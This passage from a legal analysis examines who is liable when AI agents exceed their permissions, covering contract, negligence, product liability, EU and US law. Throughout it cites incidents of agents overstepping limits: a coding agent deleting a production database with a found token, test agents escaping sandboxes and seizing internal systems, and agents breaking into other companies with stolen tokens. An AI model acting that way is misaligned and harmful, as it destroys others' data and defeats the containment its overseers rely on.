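| An outsider trusted it | The principal is bound by appearances it created | The outsider needs another ground, such as the ordinary rules on forming contracts |
| It claimed authority it didn't have | The outsider can sue the agent | Nobody to sue except the people behind it |
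| It damages someone's property while working | An employer is liable for an employee's wrong | The victim generally has to show that a person or company was at fault |

In contract law, courts generally hold people to what their words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe, so a customer who accepts an offer from a company's sales bot can argue that the company made the offer. A shop that receives an order from a customer's AI agent is in a less secure position, because it may see only a login and a saved card. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled when such an agent binds the consumer, and thinks the answer will depend on what the consumer delegated, what the setup led the shop to believe and what confirmations were built in.

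In tort, calling the software a tool can leave the victim worse off, because a tool's owner can't blame the tool but isn't automatically liable when it malfunctions. The rule in Limpus applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and a program can't commit one because it owes nobody a duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, reached a similar view in a non-binding statement in July 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, it found vicarious liability difficult to apply directly to AI systems, although an employer may be liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work. A rental firm suing over the PocketOS deletion would therefore look for negligence by a person, perhaps whoever left the token in the file, or by one of the companies.

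### Rules for automated contracts

For decades, courts and legislatures have needed rules about contracts made by machines. In Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking (1971), an English court accepted that a car park could make a contract with a driver through an automatic ticket machine. The contract was between the driver and the company, and nobody suggested that the machine was a party.

The main American rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start or respond to an action without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms. The Act's official commentary calls the program a tool and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Despite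 its name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. The commentary adds that programs might one day act autonomously rather than just automatically, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the law if they do.

Suppose someone tells a shopping agent to buy a printer for under $200, and it orders twenty. Under the Act, the contract can be valid even though no human approved the order. The Act's rule for mistakes protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as a customer who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. A person whose own program makes the mistake would instead have to rely on the general law of mistake or the shop's returns policy. The federal E-SIGN Act recognises contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound,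 and other law determines when that is so.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, with no exception for actions that went beyond the user's instructions. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, which have no force until a country enacts them.

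Under a separate provision, the other party can't rely on an automated system's action if, in the circumstances, the person to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person didn't expect it. A seller might assume that a household's order for twenty printers came from a small business, in which case the buyer would probably be bound by the order. If the order were for 20,000, the seller should realise that something had gone wrong.

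This rule gives outsiders roughly the protection that apparent authority would, without treating the program as a person. It protects those who reasonably took the transaction at face value, but not those who saw an obvious error and tried to profit from it. An AI agent's user may find the first condition increasingly hard to satisfy, however. If everybody knows that agents sometimes do strange things, a court could decide that a reasonable user should have expected something strange. The provision also covers only the parties to a contract, so it would not help a company whose systems an agent had broken into.

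### Four decisions

Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly about who is liable when an AI agent causes loss. Four earlier decisions about software come closest.

In State Farm v Bockhorst (1972), a driver had an accident after his car insurance lapsed, then paid the premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm argued that it shouldn't be bound by the computer's mistake, but a federal appeals court ruled that it was, because a computer follows the directions of its human programmers and the reinstatement resulted from errors by State Farm's own staff. Under this decision, a company can't disown an automated act merely because no employee chose it. But the court's description of a computer as following its programmers' directions fits an insurer's computer in 1972 much better than it fits a language model.

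In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counted when no human had been involved in the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After it failed to update some security credentials, its system lost access to outside price data, and a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the trades were a mistake and B2C2 had known it. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. B2C2's programmer had not known of any such mistake, so the contracts stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen the trades as a gross error.

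The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. With a language model, the programmer may never have thought about anything like the deal the agent makes, so asking what the programmer knew could let the agent's user keep almost any windfall. The dissent's test works better for unpredictable software and is closer to UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions. Its drawback, as IMDA notes, is less certainty, because traders would have to guess what a court would later call commercially reasonable. Neither program in the case had acted against anyone's instructions, so the judges had no reason to discuss authority.

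Moffatt v Air Canada (2024) is the closest of the four to a case of exceeded permissions. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and told a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected that idea. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650.

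Nobody at Air Canada had authorised the chatbot to change the discount policy, but the tribunal didn't consider the chatbot's authority. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The decision fits well with Limpus, since answering customers was the chatbot's job and it did the job badly. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how judges are likely to react than of what the law is. The case also concerned a false statement to a customer the airline had invited to ask, so a court could accept the decision and still hesitate to hold a principal responsible for an agent that broke into a stranger's computer.

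In Mobley v Workday, a case in federal court in California, Derek Mobley claims that he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In 2024 the judge let the main claims proceed because American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the task of rejecting applicants. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the court as reasoning that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent, but the alleged agent is Workday itself, which, unlike its tools, can sign contracts and pay damages.

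Mobley shows how a software provider can become a legal agent without a court having to decide whether the software itself can be one. The case offers little guidance on acts outside an agent's authority, since the employers had bought the software to screen applicants. The court decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that Workday had discriminated.

### What scholars and Singapore's working group propose

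Kolt uses agency law as a guide to what is likely to go wrong with AI agents, but doesn't propose applying it to them directly. Principals usually know less than their agents about what the agents are doing, which is why a human agent has a duty to report important facts. It is hard to say what a program "knows", let alone whether it has reported it. Loyalty is a problem because the companies that build agents for users have interests of their own. Delegation is also a problem because a human agent can generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Under that rule, the OpenAI agent that assigned work to hundreds of others would have needed OpenAI's permission.

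Kolt thinks the usual remedies will often fail, because bonuses and penalties don't influence a program as they do a person, and people can't supervise an agent that works faster than they can read. He proposes that agents should serve wider social interests as well as their users', that outsiders should be able to see more of what agents do, and that liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. Under this liability test, whether PocketOS's agent was "authorised" to delete the volume matters much less than the fact that PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have stopped it.

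Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for neglecting outsiders and for giving engineers nothing specific to build. Like him, they use agency law to identify problems, but they look to software engineering for solutions. An AI agent usually acts by calling other companies' APIs, and those companies can require proof of identity, limit what a request can do, or refuse it. In their example, Marla asks an agent to buy the best record player under $500. The shop checks her credentials, her bank approves the payment and can alert her to anything over $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards. They think such controls could restrain software more reliably than the law restrains people, because the controls don't require the agent to fear punishment.

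The PocketOS deletion supports their diagnosis, since a confirmation step in Railway's API would have prevented it. But somebody has to decide to build that control, and Railway extended its deletion delay to the API only after the loss. The Hugging Face intrusion is a more serious difficulty, because an API that checks only whether a token is valid will let in an agent that has stolen one. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that some agents can avoid limits based on which APIs an agent knows about by operating a computer as a person would, but they expect login and payment checks to remain a strong barrier.

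Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Desai and Riedl also propose training them to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom an agent is acting for. An agent told to spend up to $450 on a record player might buy one for $350 when the same model was on sale elsewhere for $300, because the agent's provider earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The agent has stayed within its instructions and budget, and may even have been helpful, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Staying within permissions therefore doesn't settle whether an agent has served its principal properly.

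In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because programs have no intentions, legal tests that depend on what the actor meant would let AI cause harm with nobody liable. They would instead hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use the technology to objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In their view, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human worker with a program. Desai and Riedl object that talk of "ascribing" intentions to software encourages people to think it really has them, though they accept that Ayres and Balkin end up focusing on the humans.

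A court could apply an objective standard to either the program's act or the deployer's conduct, and the choice decides many cases. Under the first approach, the deployer would be liable if the act would have been careless had a person done it, which is close to an employer's liability under Limpus. Under the second, the deployer would be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care in choosing and supervising the program, so a careful deployer would escape liability even for a terrible act. The first approach is better for victims, but the second is easier to reconcile with the idea that software is only a tool.

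IMDA's paper brings together the views of more than twenty lawyers, officials, academics and people from industry who met between March and May 2026. They considered agency law briefly but concentrated on contract and tort, which most of them thought could handle many cases with some adaptation. When an agent follows its instructions, they suggest, the law can "look through" it to the person who gave the instructions. When it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act. But they also saw a danger that whoever controls an agent could then disclaim responsibility just by showing that it had behaved unexpectedly.

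Chesterman (2026) draws a similar line in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, expecting the law to deal with many of the agents' mistakes but to struggle once "delegation becomes loss of control". Limpus suggests the line may be less sharp. As far as the rival was concerned, the omnibus company had lost control of its driver, but the court still made it pay.

The Singapore group's most practical suggestion for dealings between businesses is to settle the question in advance by contract. A company that lets agents buy goods and reviews the purchases once a week could insist on a right to cancel any purchase within a week. The group recognised that stronger parties would also use contract terms to push risks onto consumers. Contracts also do little to protect people who are not party to them. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no agreement with the assistant's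 user or its developer, so a contract between those two could not have restored the place.

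## Dividing compensation among developer, deployer and user

People harmed by an agent often have no contract with anyone who built or used it, and vicarious liability rarely helps them because the software isn't an employee. They usually have to prove either that a person or company was careless (negligence) or that a product was defective (product liability). If several defendants lose, the court must decide how much each pays and who bears the loss if one of them has no money.

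### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a foreseeable kind.

Whether there was a duty depends largely on the kind of harm. People whose activities put others at risk of injury or property damage generally have to take reasonable care. Courts are much more reluctant to make anyone protect strangers from purely financial loss, which is mostly what the car rental firms suffered when PocketOS lost their bookings. The firms had a contract with PocketOS but probably none with Cursor or Railway. In J'Aire v Gregory (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder hired by its landlord because his delays had cost it business. In 2019 the same court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas facility claim for lost income. The rental firms are somewhere in between, because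 Railway's hosting ultimately served them but Railway may not have known they existed.

To decide whether a defendant was careless, American lawyers often start from United States v Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

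B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. Suppose a deployer could move a powerful token out of its agent's reach for $500, and a deletion would cost $1 million. If moving the token lowers the chance of a deletion by 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected $1,000 of harm, and failing to move it would be careless. At 1 in 10,000, the expected saving is only $100, and the deployer can reasonably leave the token where it is. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, but it shows why a published warning matters. Anyone who read Anthropic's system card had a reason to use a higher probability.

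Solicitors Journal raises the question of what reasonable care could mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer can't really predict. The deployer can still choose which credentials the agent can reach, store backups elsewhere, and keep staging separate from production. The case for these precautions is stronger when the agent is less predictable.

The other parties have different duties. A model developer should test for dangerous behavior, disclose what it finds, and correct what it reasonably can. Anthropic had tested for token misuse and published the results, so a claimant would probably have to identify a fix that Anthropic could have made and didn't. An application developer can make its product stop for approval before a destructive command, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If it advertises such a safeguard, as Crane says Cursor did, customers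 have some excuse for relying on it. Operators should stop an agent when something is plainly wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff learned in June that agents were moving across its network and let the test continue, which a court might well consider careless. The ordinary user bears the least responsibility. The person whose assistant booked gym classes could hardly have expected it to remove another customer from a waiting list.

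Railway could argue that many services carry out a valid delete request immediately. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews might have avoided if the tugs had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions, which would help a claimant show that a delay was practical. Railway's decision to extend the delay to the API after the loss would be less useful, because American federal courts don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make them.

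The claimant also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which is known as the but-for test. An access token with narrow permissions limits what an agent can do even if it ignores its instructions, while a written rule may not, so claims about excessive access should be easier to win than claims about poor instructions. A defendant's own review can also supply evidence. For example, OpenAI estimated that its August monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, which would help Hugging Face if it ever sued.

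A defendant may reply that the agent's disobedience was a new cause, for which nobody else should pay. The House of Lords dealt with a similar argument in Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970). Three officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and some of the boys took one yacht and damaged another. The Home Office could be liable because the officers were there to prevent just that kind of escape by boat. OpenAI's sandboxes served much the same purpose, so the agents' escape isn't much of an excuse if OpenAI was careless about keeping them in.

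A defendant can be liable in negligence if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the details weren't. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning a boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, which was enough for liability. A court would similarly ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen a break-in at *some* outside company, and the agents' earlier escapes suggest that it should have. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks that only the first organisation this happened to could say it hadn't known its agents were capable of it. Kajunju was discussing a hacking statute that requires knowledge, but the argument is stronger in negligence, which requires only that the company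 should have known.

Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage. Negligence law doesn't normally compensate people for harm that nearly happened, however careless the defendant was. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, so PocketOS's remaining losses are mostly staff time and the cost of the interruption. The gym customer lost a place in a queue, for which a court would probably award nothing. The organisations that didn't notice Anthropic's agents breaking into their systems may have little to claim beyond the cost of checking those systems.

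### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English law reaches similar answers, according to a non-binding statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. Courts have often cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* points out, so the new one may have more influence than its formal status suggests.

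*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. That includes most cases of an agent exceeding its permissions. A January draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, "autonomous" here means that the technology's outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over what it produces. These features also make carelessness hard to prove.

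The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can largely manage without a special regime for AI (SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026)). It called that law a "well-developed flexible common law system" (quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026)). Professionals can be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Businesses can't disown false information just because a chatbot produced it.

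Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that developers of general-purpose models "will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms". This follows from the ordinary rule on foreseeability, so it protects companies such as Anthropic only as far as that rule does. It probably wouldn't protect Anthropic from liability for token misuse, because the company had already reported such misuse.

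Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was less satisfied than the taskforce. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to prevent harm. The committee and the taskforce could both be right, because it may be possible to determine who pays under existing law in nearly every case, even if the wrong party ends up paying.

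### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316 and in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

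The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which a defendant had used this defence successfully. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, and Air Canada lost. The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system's role, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted statute protects evidence on these three subjects. One supporter acknowledged that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

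If PocketOS sued Cursor in California, Cursor couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the deletion, or that PocketOS had left a powerful token unsecured. The banned defence is hard to separate from the permitted evidence, since a lawyer can easily turn "the agent acted by itself" into "nobody could have foreseen this". Under the statute, a defendant can reduce its share by blaming another *person or entity*, but it probably can't ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the software.

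### Product liability and Garcia v Character Technologies

Under product liability law, courts judge the product instead of its maker's conduct. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked wheel on one bicycle in a thousand. Manufacturing defects rarely matter for software, because every copy is the same.

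Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect. For a coding agent, a claimant might propose an alternative design that asks a human before doing anything irreversible. The developer could reply that people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. The two sides would then argue over evidence, perhaps including how often users of rival products approve deletions by mistake.

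A failure to warn is a separate defect. Few of Cursor's customers would have opened the system card in which Anthropic warned about misplaced tokens. A component supplier can sometimes rely on the company that builds the finished product to pass on a warning. That would shift attention to what Cursor told PocketOS. Legally, a warning generally doesn't excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

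Whether software counts as a product is still uncertain in the United States. The Restatement's definition centers on tangible goods but allows for other things sold and used in a similar way. In Garcia v Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go forward. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the app could be a product and that the claims were about defects in its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the language model. This could matter to a developer whose model runs inside somebody else's agent.

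The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The decision also came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true. A case about an agent that deletes a database seems simpler than one about a chatbot, because a delete command is hardly an expression of ideas. But product liability claims, like negligence claims, generally don't cover purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether erased data count as damaged property.

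### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, software will clearly count as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. According to Solicitors Journal, it expressly covers AI systems, whether standalone or part of a physical device, and imposes strict liability. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, although a substantial later modification can count as a new product.

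The manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells someone else's product under their own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable. If Anysphere sold a defective version of its coding agent, Cursor, in the EU, it would be liable as the manufacturer, and Anthropic could also be liable if its model made the agent defective. A deployer that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it to others. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

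A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the directive also allows a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, where necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. In a case about an agent, that evidence could include the logs, the developer's tests, and the agent's instructions, such as the prompt that OpenAI never published.

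Courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, they must presume causation too. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link, despite disclosure, needs to show only that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence.

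These rules would work well for a parent who tells an assistant to sort the family photographs and finds that it has deleted them. The deletion is an obvious malfunction, and the directive covers the destruction of private data, including the cost of restoring it. If the parent could restore the photographs from a backup for free, there would be no loss to compensate.

PocketOS would get nothing, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. Crane couldn't claim in his own name either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. This exclusion is stricter for data than for physical property. The directive covers a freelancer's laptop that is used partly for private purposes, but not a file used for both work and private life. The rental firms and Hugging Face are also companies, so they would be excluded too. A rental customer who arrived to find no car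 is a natural person, but a spoiled trip is neither an injury nor damage to property or data. The directive makes a large difference to consumers, but it would have helped almost none of the victims of the 2026 incidents described here, even if it had applied to all of them.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies harmed by an agent in the EU therefore still depend on their contracts and on each country's ordinary negligence law.

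### Who pays when one party cannot

Suppose a claimant overcomes these obstacles and proves a loss of $1,000,000. The court assigns 10% of the fault to the claimant because it kept poor backups, 50% to the deployer, 30% to the application developer and 10% to the model developer. The deployer is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. The application developer pays $300,000 and the model developer $100,000, so the claimant recovers $400,000. Under *joint and several liability*, each defendant is liable for the full $900,000 the defendants owe, and the claimant can collect all of it from any defendant that can pay. The two solvent defendants then divide this amount in proportion to their fault, 30 to 10, so the application developer pays $675,000 and the model developer $225,000.

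A compromise is to divide the insolvent party's share among everyone who remains, including the claimant. The insolvent deployer's $500,000 is split 10:30:10, so the claimant bears another $100,000 of the loss, the application developer pays another $300,000, and the model developer pays another $100,000.

| Rule | Claimant recovers | Application developer pays | Model developer pays | Claimant bears |
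|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several | $900,000 | $675,000 | $225,000 | $100,000 |
| Insolvent share spread over all | $800,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Developers can fairly complain that joint and several liability makes them pay for somebody else's fault. If the application developer failed too, the model developer would owe the entire $900,000 for 10% of the fault. But several liability is at least as hard on the claimant. The claimant bears $600,000 and the model developer $100,000 even though they were equally at fault, whereas the compromise treats them alike.

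Rules on joint and several liability vary from place to place. California keeps it for economic losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a database, but not for losses such as pain and suffering. The EU directive imposes it on all manufacturers and other businesses liable for the same damage. Many American states have moved towards several liability, and some bar claims by people who were mostly at fault.

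A judge or jury sets the percentages without a formula, usually by considering how blameworthy each party's conduct was and how closely it was connected to the harm. *Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, proposes some structure for this judgment. A court would examine an AI system's observable features, treating its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intention, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the standard of care. It would then place these in a causal graph and trace responsibility back through the system to developers, deployers and users, without making the system a legal person. The safety features seem the most useful evidence, because people chose them and a claimant can compare them with alternatives. An agent's persistence is less useful until someone has shown who trained or instructed it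 to persist.

### Negligence compared with strict liability

Some lawyers think claimants shouldn't have to prove carelessness. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under strict liability, whoever runs the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that this would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to profit.

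Solicitors Journal discusses two precedents. Rylands v Fletcher, an English case from the 1860s about a flooded mine, made people liable for dangerous things they bring onto their land for an unusual purpose if those things escape. An agent getting out of a sandbox could be compared to such an escape, though English courts have since kept the rule within narrow limits. The other precedent is the law on animals, under which keepers of wild animals are strictly liable for the harm the animals do, while keepers of domestic animals generally have to be at fault or to know that the particular animal is dangerous. A scheduling assistant is more like a domestic animal. But OpenAI restarted its tests after its agents had taken control of internal systems, so it might have been liable even under the rule for domestic animals.

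Probably the best argument for strict liability is the economist Steven Shavell's in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), that a negligence rule encourages people to be careful each time they do something, but not to do it less often. Suppose each run of a hacking test is worth $300 to a developer and causes expected harm of $500 to outsiders even when the developer takes every reasonable precaution. The developer runs the test under negligence because it pays nothing for that harm, but not under strict liability, where it expects to pay $500. A court could in principle hold that running the test was itself careless, but courts usually examine how someone did something and seldom how often they did it.

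The best reply is that strict liability can stop worthwhile tests. With the same numbers, suppose the test is also worth $1,000 to the public because it shows that a model is dangerous before anyone releases it. The benefits now far exceed the harm, but strict liability would still stop the test, since the developer would pay for the harm and collect only $300 of the benefit. AISI runs such tests for the public's benefit, and a rule that made every tester pay for every escape could lead to less testing of the most dangerous models.

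Under strict liability, a careful company should have fewer accidents and therefore pay less, so critics are less persuasive when they also object that it treats careful and careless companies alike. A stronger objection is that customers will stop protecting themselves if the developer always pays. Reducing compensation when the claimant was at fault addresses much of this problem.

Strict liability seems easiest to justify for harm to strangers like Hugging Face, who had no say in whether the agents ran and couldn't inspect them. It is harder to justify for harm to a business customer like PocketOS, which chose the tool and could have limited its access.

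### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Existing law mostly makes creators liable only when they were careless or their product was defective, which is narrower than the strict liability Bessent seems to describe. Few precedents establish who pays or how careful a developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in Stanciuc's article that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". In *Liability Could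 Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) accepts that lawsuits could make AI companies safer, but only if the law changes first.

The administration's position is also hard to reconcile with a "light-touch" federal framework described in The Fulcrum, under which liability should not be open-ended and developers should not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools. The two are compatible only if "misuse" excludes harm the agent caused without being asked.

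Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, disagrees with the White House about new legislation. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, he called AI agents "a product" and said that people who make one recklessly should answer for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. The next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes civil and criminal liability for developers who fail to adopt reasonable safeguards and who knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, so the bill seems to demand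 more of developers than a recklessness standard would. It covers only hacking, so it might have helped Hugging Face but not PocketOS.

At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law's flexibility but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Two draft bills move in that direction. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released for discussion on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Both bills focus on third parties, for whom the argument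 for strict liability is strongest.

Other proposals build on product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer that had modified or misused a system could also be liable, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. This would protect small deployers, but those that expected a solvent developer to be sued with them would have less incentive to be careful.

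The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers only the largest general-purpose models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, and would rule out the defence that the model "acted on its own", as California has. According to the institute's summary, only frontier developers will be liable, but a later line allows courts to hold distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable too. Under that later provision, a small application developer in the worked example could owe $675,000.

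Two further Senate drafts would impose a duty of care. The Trump America AI Act of March 2026 would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A September draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The final wording would determine whether those include California's ban on blaming the AI. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

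## Unauthorised access and the problem of intent

Hacking statutes come closer than any other law to describing what an agent does when it breaks into a system. They make unauthorised access an offence in itself, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a product was defective or that anyone took too few precautions. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and no human seems to have intended the incidents of 2026.

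### What the statutes forbid

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. Its broadest provision applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information, and it covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue if the violation cost them at least $5,000 within a year, but they too must prove that the access was intentional.

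Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an outsider accesses a computer "without authorization". Someone who is allowed to use the computer "exceeds authorized access" by using that access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts disagreed for years about whether this definition made it a crime to break an employer's rules.

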